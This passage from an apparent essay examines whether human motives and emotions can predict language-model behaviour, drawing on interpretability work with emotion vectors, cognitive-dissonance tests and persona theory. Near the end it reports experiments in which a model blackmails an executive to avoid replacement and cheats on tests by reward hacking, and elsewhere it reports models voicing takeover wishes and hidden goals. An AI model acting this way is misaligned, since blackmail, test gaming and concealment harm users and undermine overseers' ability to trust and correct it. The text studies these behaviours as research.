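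The opposite mistake is to accept a match too easily. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's symptom features activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these led to the answer "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits another illness the model had also represented.

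The researchers describe this as "a process that mirrors clinical diagnostic thinking". The intervention is evidence that the answer depended on a representation of the illness. But almost any competent method of diagnosis goes from symptoms to a possible illness and then to further symptoms, so a match at this level gives little reason to think the model weighs evidence as doctors do. To show that, a researcher would need to know how doctors combine symptoms and where they tend to go wrong.

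A level of description is useful if serious theories of the human process make different predictions at that level. For addition, carrying is at such a level, because column addition requires it and the model's parallel paths do not. Describing the voltage in a neuron is too detailed, and "turns two numbers into their sum" is too general.

Researchers can still choose the level that suits their conclusion, especially once they have seen the results. Millière and Rathkopf expect ideas about an ability and discoveries about its mechanism to change each other as research proceeds, so it would be unreasonable to fix every definition permanently. But a researcher can fix the level before a particular experiment. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they labelled and grouped the model's features before measuring the effects of their interventions.

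### The charge of anthropocentric bias

Asking whether a model uses a human method may look like the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf warn against. In their view, a model that adds by an unfamiliar method is competent if the method works reliably on new cases.

Claude 3.5 Haiku comes fairly close to their example. Its features for last digits helped with journal dates and were also active in tables of astronomical measurements, so they don't just store answers to familiar sums. It would be chauvinistic to call this addition fake because the model doesn't carry digits.

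People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from what people write, so one might argue that human thought is the only proper standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they regard these as a guide to what to look for that researchers may later revise. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) similarly argue that assumptions based on humans are often useful but also keep researchers from exploring alternatives. Their examples include the assumptions that models have to reason in natural language and that researchers should test them on benchmarks designed for humans.

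These are good arguments against using the human method as a test of competence, but not against asking whether a model uses that method, which is a factual question. Anyone who wants to know whether a finding about human addition also holds for a model has to ask it. For example, carrying slows people down, but that gives no reason to expect sums with a carry to be harder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, however well it adds.

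Bias can also enter through how researchers treat errors. Psychologists often explain a human mistake as a failure of performance, caused by tiredness or distraction, that leaves the underlying ability intact. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers seldom explain models' mistakes this way. In Studdiford and Lupyan's results, irrelevant content misled most people on the stew problem. If being misled in this way proves that a model is not really reasoning, then by the same standard most people were not really reasoning about that problem either.

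Some researchers have also used the distinction between ability and performance to dismiss language models as evidence about human language, arguing that the models capture only how people use it. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) argues that this dismissal is premature, because researchers can test ideas about what people know and how they could have learned it by controlling what a model learns from and then intervening on its internal states. Such an experiment can show that a proposed mechanism can produce the human pattern, which makes it a candidate explanation even before anyone has looked for it in people.

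## Which kind of match an analogy to human motives needs

Studdiford and Lupyan reasoned from a mechanism in language models to one in people. Users of these models often reason the other way, from human motives to a model's. Suppose a user shows a weak essay to an assistant built on a language model, and the assistant praises it. The user remembers colleagues who praised bad work because they wanted to be liked, and concludes that the assistant wants to be liked too. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

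1. People who praise weak work do so because they want to be liked.
2. The assistant praises weak work.
3. So the assistant has something like a want to be liked.
4. So it will act on that want in other situations, for example by hiding its own mistakes.

Line 4 matters most in practice. An assistant whose only fault is overpraising essays is a nuisance, but one that wants to be liked might also tell a user that a faulty program works.

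### The link between the behaviour and the motive

An analogical argument uses known similarities between two things to support a further one. Not every similarity strengthens the argument. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with an example from Peter Achinstein. Having the same colour relates swans in the same formal way that having the same length relates line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this doesn't justify inferring that line segments of the same length do too.

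An argument from analogy can be weaker even when the things compared are more alike. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more now than it did then, but the cold makes life there less likely. Similarly, an assistant that flatters users in exactly the phrases people use resembles people more closely than one that flatters in other words. But copying would also produce those phrases, so the closer resemblance does not necessarily strengthen the case that the assistant has a human motive.

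The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns. She called the similarities between the columns horizontal relations and the connections within each column vertical relations.

| People | The assistant |
|---|---|
| Praise weak work | Praises weak work |
| Want to be liked, which causes the praise | Unknown |
| Hide mistakes because of the same want | Unknown |

The praise is the only known horizontal relation here. The inference depends on the vertical relations, because the want matters only as the cause of the praise and of other behavior. Hesse required that the vertical relations be causal and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the second column. She also rejected an analogy if the second column was known to lack something essential to the first.

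Bartha's own account has two conditions. *Prior association* requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known feature and the inferred one. *Potential for generalization* requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the two cases.

The argument about the essay is shaky on both counts. People also praise weak work out of kindness, or because they haven't read it, so even in people praise is only loosely connected to wanting to be liked. The bigger problem is that post-training uses people's ratings of replies. If raters preferred praise, training would have made praise more likely whether or not the assistant acquired anything like a desire.

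Bartha thinks Hesse's causal condition is too strict, and he offers a prediction by Benjamin Franklin as a counterexample. In 1749, Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour, crooked path and smell. He predicted that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal, although he knew of no causal link between that property and the other twelve. A long list of humanlike behaviours does not support a humanlike motive in the same way, because developers train language models to produce the text that people produce, whereas nobody had shaped lightning to resemble a laboratory spark.

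Franklin also proposed an experiment to check his prediction. Bartha points out that many analogical arguments aim only to show that an idea deserves investigation, without making it probable to any particular degree. The argument about the essay gives a researcher a reason to test whether the assistant wants to be liked.

### Matching the evidence to the conclusion

Many conclusions that people draw from humanlike behaviour do not require a motive at all.

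| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant will praise similar essays | An output match on such essays, including an error match |
| Its replies vary as teachers' replies do | A population match |
| It will reply as one particular teacher would | An individual match |
| It will hide its mistakes, or change its behaviour when the incentives change | A state with the same causal role as the human motive |
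| It feels a desire to be liked | None of these is enough |

A researcher can forecast answers in a familiar situation without considering what produces them. For example, Centaur predicted new participants' choices in familiar games, although nobody had established how it did so. When the forecast is about particular essays, it also matters whether the model's errors match people's. Claims about groups and individuals need the kinds of fidelity that Ahn and colleagues distinguished.

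Forecasting what a model will do in a new situation, or under new incentives, is harder because there may be no human or model answers to compare. To make such a forecast, a researcher needs to know whether the model has a state that does what the motive does in people. The *causal role* of a motive includes what raises it, what it drives, how it trades off against other things, and when it stops. Hunger, for example, rises when a person goes without food, drives a search for food by whatever means are available, competes with fear, and stops after a meal.

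Applied to the assistant, this gives different predictions for a want to be liked and for a mere habit of praising essays.

| | Want to be liked | Habit of praising essays |
|---|---|---|
| What raises it | Signs that the user is displeased | A request for comments on an essay |
| What it drives | Praise, agreement, hiding mistakes | Praise for essays |
| How it trades off | Gives way when a false answer would cost enough | Takes no account of the cost |
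| When it ceases | When nobody will react to the reply | When the topic changes |

A useful test would involve a user who likes blunt critics. Someone who wanted to be liked would criticise this user's essay, while a system with only a habit of praising would still praise it. The user must not ask for bluntness, because an assistant that simply follows requests would then be blunt too. A better experiment would reveal the preference through the user's reactions to earlier replies, then check whether the assistant adjusts in the same way in conversations on other topics.

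### The gaming problem

A comparison with animals helps show why the assistant's behaviour is such weak evidence. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch make this comparison in an essay on sentience, the capacity to feel, available from YFile (2023), York University's news site. They begin with LaMDA, a Google language model that produced a report of "a very deep fear of being turned off" in an exchange with the engineer Blake Lemoine. Such a report from a person is evidence of fear, but LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human text, including many descriptions of feelings that other people had found believable.

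Andrews and Birch use the term *gaming problem* for cases where a system that feels nothing draws on human-generated data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it has feelings. Gaming does not require an intention to deceive. A system whose objective is to raise user satisfaction might learn to seem sentient just because users who believe it has feelings are more satisfied.

The problem also affects behaviour other than speech. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces, so doctors can practise judging how hard to press. The robot registers pressure and turns it into an expression modelled on a typical human response. Unlike a person's, the robot's pained face isn't a good sign of pain.

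Octopuses and crabs, unlike language models, have not learned from human text what people find convincing. So when an animal nurses a wound, or gives up something it values to escape a harmful stimulus only when the stimulus is severe, pain is a good explanation. Birch draws the same contrast between a mouse and a language model in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*.

When researchers tried a version of the trade-off test on language models, most of the models gave up points in a game once the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold, according to TechSpot. In an animal, this would be one of the better markers of feeling. But a language model could have learned from text that people make such trade-offs, and the researchers warned that a system without feelings might make them too.

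Andrews and Birch's argument applies to motives too, since human text also records what people do when they want approval or fear a loss. But they go slightly too far when they claim that a marker loses its value as evidence once a system can game it. How much value remains depends on how likely the behaviour would be without the motive.

In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, as morphine did. He guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curved tail was a valuable clue because no drug other than morphine was known to cause it.

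As with Centaur, invented numbers can show how much a clue is worth. Suppose a researcher is 20% confident that an assistant has a certain motive. An assistant with the motive would show the behaviour with probability 0.9, but because human text contains so many examples of it, an assistant without the motive would show it with probability 0.8. After seeing the behaviour, the researcher's confidence should be

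(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

Suppose the researcher instead changes the internal state that seems to act as the motive, and the assistant's behavior changes across several tasks in the way we would expect from the motive. This result has a probability of 0.6 if the assistant has the motive and 0.1 if it does not. The first probability is not higher because the researcher may have picked the wrong state. The table adds an animal for comparison.

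| Evidence, starting from 20% | Probability with the motive | Probability without it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in an animal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Behaviour in a language model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Intervention in a language model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |

The predicted response to the intervention is stronger evidence of the motive than the behaviour is. An assistant with the motive is 6 times as likely as one without it to respond as predicted (0.6 against 0.1), but only 1.125 times as likely to show the behaviour (0.9 against 0.8).

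The absence of a behaviour can still count against a motive. If the assistant doesn't show the behaviour, the researcher's confidence should fall from 20% to about 11%, close to the 10% that would remain after a failed intervention. Researchers can also make behaviour more informative by testing for conduct that human text would not lead a model to produce, which lowers the 0.8 probability of seeing the behaviour without the motive.

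The figure of 0.1 for the intervention is realistic only if the result would be unlikely without the motive. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge constantly, but that is little evidence that it had ever had a motive involving the bridge. Similarly, if amplifying a "flattery" feature produces more flattery, the feature may represent only a style of speech. The result would be more convincing evidence of a motive if the same change also made the assistant hide its mistakes and speak more bluntly to users who like blunt critics.

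### Why felt desire is a separate question

Andrews and Birch recommend looking for features of a system's internal organisation that it cannot game, such as the kinds of computation it performs. But they think current theories of consciousness cannot identify the right features, because researchers built them on evidence from humans. Even a complete account of how conscious and unconscious processing differ in people would not show which differences are essential and which are accidents of human biology. They hope that comparing animals in which sentience may have evolved separately, such as octopuses, insects and vertebrates, will show which features recur.

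Researchers can establish a causal role without solving this problem. If interventions showed that an assistant has a state that increases in response to displeasure, causes flattery and concealment, and gives way when the stakes are high, they would justify predictions about its behaviour. A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the assistant feels anything. The assistant's own statement would not settle the question either. Birch says in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* that if a system reports pain, "we can't simply infer that there is any actual pain".

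A much closer process match would carry more weight. Andrews and Birch say that if a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain showed the animal's pain markers, we would have good reason to take the possibility of pain seriously. Language models are very different from such an emulation.

### When a predictive pattern is enough

Some philosophers would object that we don't need to look for an internal state, even for motives. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Lederman have examined language models from this perspective. On this view, an assistant wants to be liked if attributing that desire to it reliably predicts what it does.

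This view has a good deal in its favour. People attribute motives to one another every day without examining anyone's brain, and they would continue to do so whatever neuroscientists found there. The standard is also hard to meet, because the attributed beliefs and desires have to be coherent, fairly simple and accurate in their predictions. An assistant's praise for one essay would not be enough to establish a motive. An interpretationist would also want to know how the assistant responds to users who like blunt critics.

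Beckmann and Butlin contrast interpretationists with representationalists, who accept the same tests but also look for an internal representation that plays the right role. If a user mentions a personal fact and the model refers to it later, an interpretationist may say that the model formed a belief. A representationalist may agree, but would check whether a representation of that fact influenced the later reply.

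For forecasting, the two views differ less than they seem to. Interpretationists need the pattern to hold in untried situations, and internal evidence can help them judge whether it will. The two views disagree most about something like Block's machine, which replies sensibly by looking up stored conversations. If attributing desires to the machine predicted its replies well enough, interpretationists would apparently have to say that it had desires. That is a serious problem for a theory of what a motive is, but it matters less for forecasts about actual models, which cannot work as Block's machine does.

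Interpretationism also raises the question of what has the motive. A model takes part in huge numbers of conversations and behaves very differently across them. Goldstein and Lederman accept that attributing one set of beliefs and desires to the whole model doesn't predict its behaviour adequately. Beckmann and Butlin consider the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in a single conversation, a better candidate. If they are right, line 4 of the argument may be false even when line 3 is true, because a want that appears in one conversation may be absent from the next.

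Birch doubts that anything lasting exists even within a conversation. On his view, little more than the transcript connects the computation for one token with the computation for the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models also pass internal information forward. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This answers the claim that too little connects the computations, but it does not show that any of these links carries a motive.

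### Carrying human psychology over to the assistant

Other researchers think human psychology is a good guide to these systems because of how developers train them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, distinguish the language model from the Assistant, the character whose replies the model produces. To predict text by and about people, a model has to learn how people with different beliefs, goals and personalities behave. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. The researchers say it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the model, but that it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as one does to a character in a novel.

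Unlike the argument about the essay, this account can support predictions about other behavior. In human writing, people who flatter others to be liked also tend to hide their mistakes. If a model has learned this connection and portrays the Assistant as such a person, the Assistant should hide its mistakes too. Training on human text makes flattery poor evidence of a motive, but if the model does portray a character who flatters to be liked, that training makes the character's other conduct easier to predict.

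The best evidence that Marks and colleagues offer comes from two experiments with nearly the same training data. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This broader change did not occur when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the training rewarded the same code both times. In a person, unrequested sabotage suggests malice, while writing insecure code on request suggests only cooperation. We can therefore predict the difference by reasoning about motives, but not from the behaviour alone.

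Researchers have also intervened on representations of personas. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature increased the behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. This is better evidence of a causal role than the model's statements, because it links a trait learned from human text to behaviour in new situations.

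Even so, knowing that a model portrays a character does not identify the character's motive. A kind teacher, a coward and a salesman might all praise the same essay. The character also doesn't have to be human. Human psychology would have been a poor guide to the answer in one test, where researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

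Understanding the Assistant may also be insufficient, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much their model leaves out. On one extreme view, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the other, it is an alien agent, known in the field as a *shoggoth*, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. An intermediate possibility is a *router*, a simple mechanism that selects which persona to use. If developers rewarded user engagement, a router might learn to switch to whichever persona kept the user talking, even though no persona had that goal.

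One of their hypothetical examples shows why this matters for forecasts. A model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who does not know. The model would give the same answers about the Olympics in both cases, but only a lying Alice gives a reason to expect lies about other subjects.

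One result suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and ended the text just before the result. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The same preference appeared across many variants, whereas before post-training the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. This looks like a preference acting through an unusual means, as a motive might, but the researchers note that the Assistant's traits may simply leak into other text.

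A model can also drift away from the Assistant character, for example in emotional conversations. Research summarised by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, suggests that post-training ties models to the Assistant only loosely. A forecast based on the Assistant's motives therefore also has to assume that the model will still be acting as the Assistant.

### Predicting people without resembling them

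Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the inference that a model trained on human text has a humanlike mind. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that training teaches a model to predict human errors, which is different from making them. Someone who can predict all of another person's mistakes and act them out need not be as error-prone as that person. He also thinks that predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person, so he would be surprised if models solved it by thinking as people do.

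Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the point in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She doesn't become drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she did. They argue that a model can likewise predict how an angry person will behave, and produce that behaviour, without being angry.

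People often predict someone's anger by feeling some of it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only because people share the same basic brain structure, so each can use their own brain as a template for someone else's. A language model starts training without this similarity to people.

Their argument is a good reason not to infer a feeling or a human algorithm from humanlike text, but it is a weaker objection to predicting behaviour. To play a particular drunk, the actress needs a good idea of how drink affects him, including what makes him quarrelsome and what calms him down. While she stays in the role, that knowledge shapes her behaviour much as drink shapes his, so anyone who wants to predict what her character will do next can reason about the drunk.

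The forecast fails if the actress stops acting or changes the performance to suit herself. The important question is therefore whether the model has goals apart from the character's, which is what distinguishes the shoggoth from the operating system. Separate goals seem natural for the actress because she has a life outside the bar, but the story is not evidence about whether a language model has anything comparable. One reader made a similar objection to the 2023 post, that training a model on a prediction task does not determine what kind of system results.

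Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out a machine having something like a human mental state, but they hold that anyone who expects a humanlike interior needs a further argument for it. The experiments on insecure code and persona features begin to provide one, at least for causal roles.

### The same role without the same algorithm

To predict what a model will do in new situations from an analogy to a human motive, the model's state must play the same causal role as the motive, but the model need not follow the human algorithm in detail. Octopus brains are organised very differently from human ones, yet researchers can predict that an octopus in pain will protect a wound and avoid the place where the injury happened. These predictions depend on what the state responds to and what it makes the animal do, and much less on how its neurons compute the response. Researchers can likewise predict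 the behaviour of an assistant that wants to be liked, as long as its state responds to displeasure, produces varied efforts to please and gives way to other considerations as the human want does.

This standard is stricter than an output match because it also covers situations where nobody has compared model and human answers. It is looser than requiring the same algorithm, which would rule out many forecasts that work. Its level of detail is also useful, since a want and a habit lead to different predictions at this level. Researchers who look for cognitive dissonance or emotion in models need results of this kind before they can predict a model's behavior in other situations.

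A critic can reply that we know a causal role only from the conditions in which it has been tested, while the most important forecasts concern other conditions. In Flanagan's example, a program given the numbers 1 to 5 printed each one back and so seemed to be copying its input, but when given 6 it printed 126. What a system does outside the tested range depends on its mechanism. People can apply what they know about a motive in one person to another without knowing the algorithm, because shared biology gives them reason to expect similar limits in both. They have no such reason with a language model, so the critic may conclude that only a detailed process match would make the forecast reliable.

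The critic is right that a role can break down without warning. That is a reason to study the mechanism to find the role's limits, but the mechanism does not have to be human. Suppose researchers discover that an assistant's efforts to please depend on a marker that labels part of the text as the user's. They could then predict that these efforts may disappear when the assistant works alone, even though no human motive depends on such a marker. If they have tested the assistant only in conversations about essays and code, they have fairly good grounds for predicting how it will behave in conversations about tax returns, but much weaker grounds for predicting how it will behave during a week of negotiating with other programs.

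## Tests for humanlike motives in language models

To predict a model's behavior from a human motive, researchers need to find a state in the model that plays the same causal role as the motive does in people. Experiments on cognitive dissonance, emotion, traits learned from stories and the choice of goals bear on whether models have such states. Some only compare a model's answers with people's, while others change the model's internal activity or training and observe the effects.

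### Essays for and against Putin

People who write an essay against their own view often change that view. Someone who opposes single-payer healthcare but agrees to write an argument for it tends to like the policy better afterwards. The change is larger when the writer feels free to refuse, or occurs only then. The classic explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when they notice they have acted against their attitudes. Someone whose boss ordered the essay can blame the boss, but a volunteer has no such excuse and can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the policy isn't so bad.

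Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for this effect. In each of 150 separate conversations, the model wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then answered four questions about Putin, such as how good a leader he is, on seven-point scales. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions. Even so, the positive essays raised its average rating by about one standard deviation, and the negative essays lowered it by about as much.

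A language model might do this because it tends to continue in the tone of the preceding text. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, after the *context window*, the text a model can use when it computes the next token. They argued that such an effect should not depend on whether the model had chosen its essay. In 900 further conversations, they ordered GPT-4o to write an essay in half the prompts. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful because they already had more of the other. Experiments on people often use this instruction. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that being given a choice would make no difference to GPT-4o, but it did. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations.

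| Essay | Ordered | "Freely" chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays grew from 1.76 to 2.32 standard deviations. Another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rated the essays' quality and how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice, so better essays do not explain the larger gap.

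Choice increased GPT-4o's shift, as it does in people, but the size of the effect doesn't match the human one. About three quarters of the gap appeared even when the prompt ordered the essay, whereas dissonance theory predicts little change in people under orders. Lehr and colleagues accept that the context window may explain that part. They also describe the overall effects as far larger than any in human research. One reason may be that repeated runs of one model vary less than people do, which inflates any effect measured against the spread of answers.

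### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that a context window effect is not an alternative explanation to dissonance, because everything in a conversation affects a model through its context window. The question is why this particular text has this effect. Models also respond strongly to trivial changes in wording, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the effect of choice is different.

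Three replications of the 150-conversation study also included conversations in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings followed the essay's tone whether the model or the user provided it. Someone who has only read another person's essay has not acted against their own attitudes, so the basic shift in ratings does not require dissonance.

But Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments don't explain why choice widened the gap. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and offered new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence. The most informative experiment would vary choice and authorship together. If choice widened the gap only for the model's own essays, an explanation would have to involve authorship. Dissonance would be hard to defend as the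 explanation if choice also widened the gap for an essay that a stranger had chosen to write.

The choice effect also has a simpler explanation. If a writer volunteered to praise Putin, a reader will expect the writer to like him more than if the writer had been ordered to praise him. A model that predicts what the writer would say next could make the same inference. The model might also have learned the effect from descriptions of dissonance experiments, which would be another case of the gaming problem.

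The inference from the writer's behaviour closely resembles the process described by *self-perception theory*, in which people work out their own attitudes from what they have done, much as an observer would. The theory explains the human results without assuming that people feel discomfort. If the theory is right, the effect may not involve a motive even in people, and finding the same effect in GPT-4o would not be evidence that the model has one.

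### Vectors for 171 emotions

Lehr and colleagues could study only GPT-4o's answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) could also examine and change a model's internal activity, because they work at Anthropic, which makes the model they studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and for each one had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. They told the model not to use the word or its synonyms. They then recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns that varied in unemotional text. Each resulting *emotion vector* is a list of numbers that describes a direction in the model's activity. Researchers can measure how strongly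 the activity points in that direction, or *steer* the model by adding or subtracting some of the vector while it runs.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and feeling great. When the researchers raised only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The main direction of variation among the vectors also had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

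Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this arrangement surprising, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives good reason to agree. It used static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could distinguish emotions, even in stories that avoided naming them. Decoding an emotion from a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond associations between words. However, averaged word vectors cannot test the Tylenol result, because almost nothing changes in that case except a number, and they are irrelevant to the effects of steering.

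A second doubt is whether a vector labelled "desperate" represents desperation or is just a general signal that something is wrong. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) studied six small open-weight models using 96 short scenes without emotion words, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and a small urn nearby. Probes separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. They were less accurate at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, and scored 1–7% lower on these scenes than on texts that named emotions. When Keeman patched activity from one emotional text into another, it transferred the information that the text was emotional, but not which emotion it conveyed.

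These models had at most about 9 billion parameters, and the larger ones lost less accuracy without emotion words. Keeman's scenes also don't fully exclude word associations, because a word like "urn" suggests grief without being an emotion word. Still, given this result, researchers who steer with one unpleasant emotion should check that other unpleasant emotions have different effects.

### Steering preferences, cheating and blackmail

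Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors affected what the model said it preferred. They paired 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose one from each pair. They then used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used to rank chess players.

Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that wins half its contests against an equally popular one would win about 77% of them after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303.

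The next test used seven programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a function could pass by checking a few of them and applying a formula, but it would give wrong totals for other lists. Exploiting a test this way is called *reward hacking*.

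In the blackmail test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from company emails that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised such scenarios as tests so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

The table gives the results for the list task and for one version of the blackmail scenario, with the same strength of steering throughout.

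| Steering | Cheated on the list task | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 100% | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) attributes the 72% to adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, but these were separate experiments. Across all seven programming tasks, with steering twice as strong, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" suppressed to about 70% with it increased.

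Other emotions had different effects, which answers the doubt that Keeman's results raise. Adding either "sad" or "happy" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone was not the cause. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but with a lot of it, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then showed few moral reservations.

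Steering changed what the model did, not just its style. On the list task, adding "desperate" made the model cheat without any visible sign of desperation in its reasoning, though suppressing "calm" did leave signs, including outbursts in capital letters. By contrast, amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature in an earlier Claude model mostly changed what the model talked about.

In a run without steering, activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model's solutions kept failing the tests, peaked around when the model decided to use the shortcut, and fell after the tests passed. Together with the steering results, this is good evidence that the model has a state that plays part of the causal role desperation plays in people.

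One weakness is that subtracting a vector can do more than remove a state. If the state is already absent at some point in the text, subtracting its vector there pushes the model towards something like the opposite. The 0% rates may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it is unusually composed, rather than when it is simply not desperate. A cleaner experiment would replace the "desperate" component of the model's activity after a failed test with the level recorded after a passed one.

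Even with that experiment, desperation would not be a motive in the sense of a state that leads a system to pursue a particular outcome. In the programming tasks the model was trying to pass tests, and in the blackmail scenario it was trying to avoid replacement. Desperation made it more willing to break rules to reach whatever goal the situation had given it. Knowing this still helps with forecasting, but a forecaster also has to know what the model is trying to achieve.

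### A character's emotion or the model's own

The "desperate" vector was active when Alex planned the blackmail and also earlier, when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. To find out whose emotions the vectors represent, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a person and an assistant felt different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. They found the same two sets when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no vectors specific to the Assistant, though they can't rule out that some exist.

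They conclude that the vectors belong to general machinery for portraying characters, which the model mostly acquired before post-training. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. As with the actress who plays the drunks in a bar, a forecast based on Alex's desperation can succeed even if only the character is desperate, and not the model, as long as the model stays in the role.

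The forecast also depends on how long the state lasts. Someone who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the emotion vectors mostly reflected whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues that included hidden and unexpressed emotions. It did well on most kinds of new dialogue. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

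A lasting state may exist in a form that these methods missed, or the model may work out the appropriate emotion afresh at each step from the text so far. The difference could affect how a model behaves if, for example, it has failed a test ten times and someone replaces the record of its attempts with a neutral summary of the remaining work. A person in that position would still be frustrated, but a model that reconstructs its emotions from the text might show no sign of frustration.

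The researchers use the term *functional emotions* for humanlike patterns of behaviour that these representations help to produce, and say that these patterns imply nothing about feelings. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) holds, more cautiously, that the best evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. The choice of name matters little for forecasts, because a concept that becomes more active with failure and makes cheating more likely supports the same prediction under any name.

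### Traits learned from human characters

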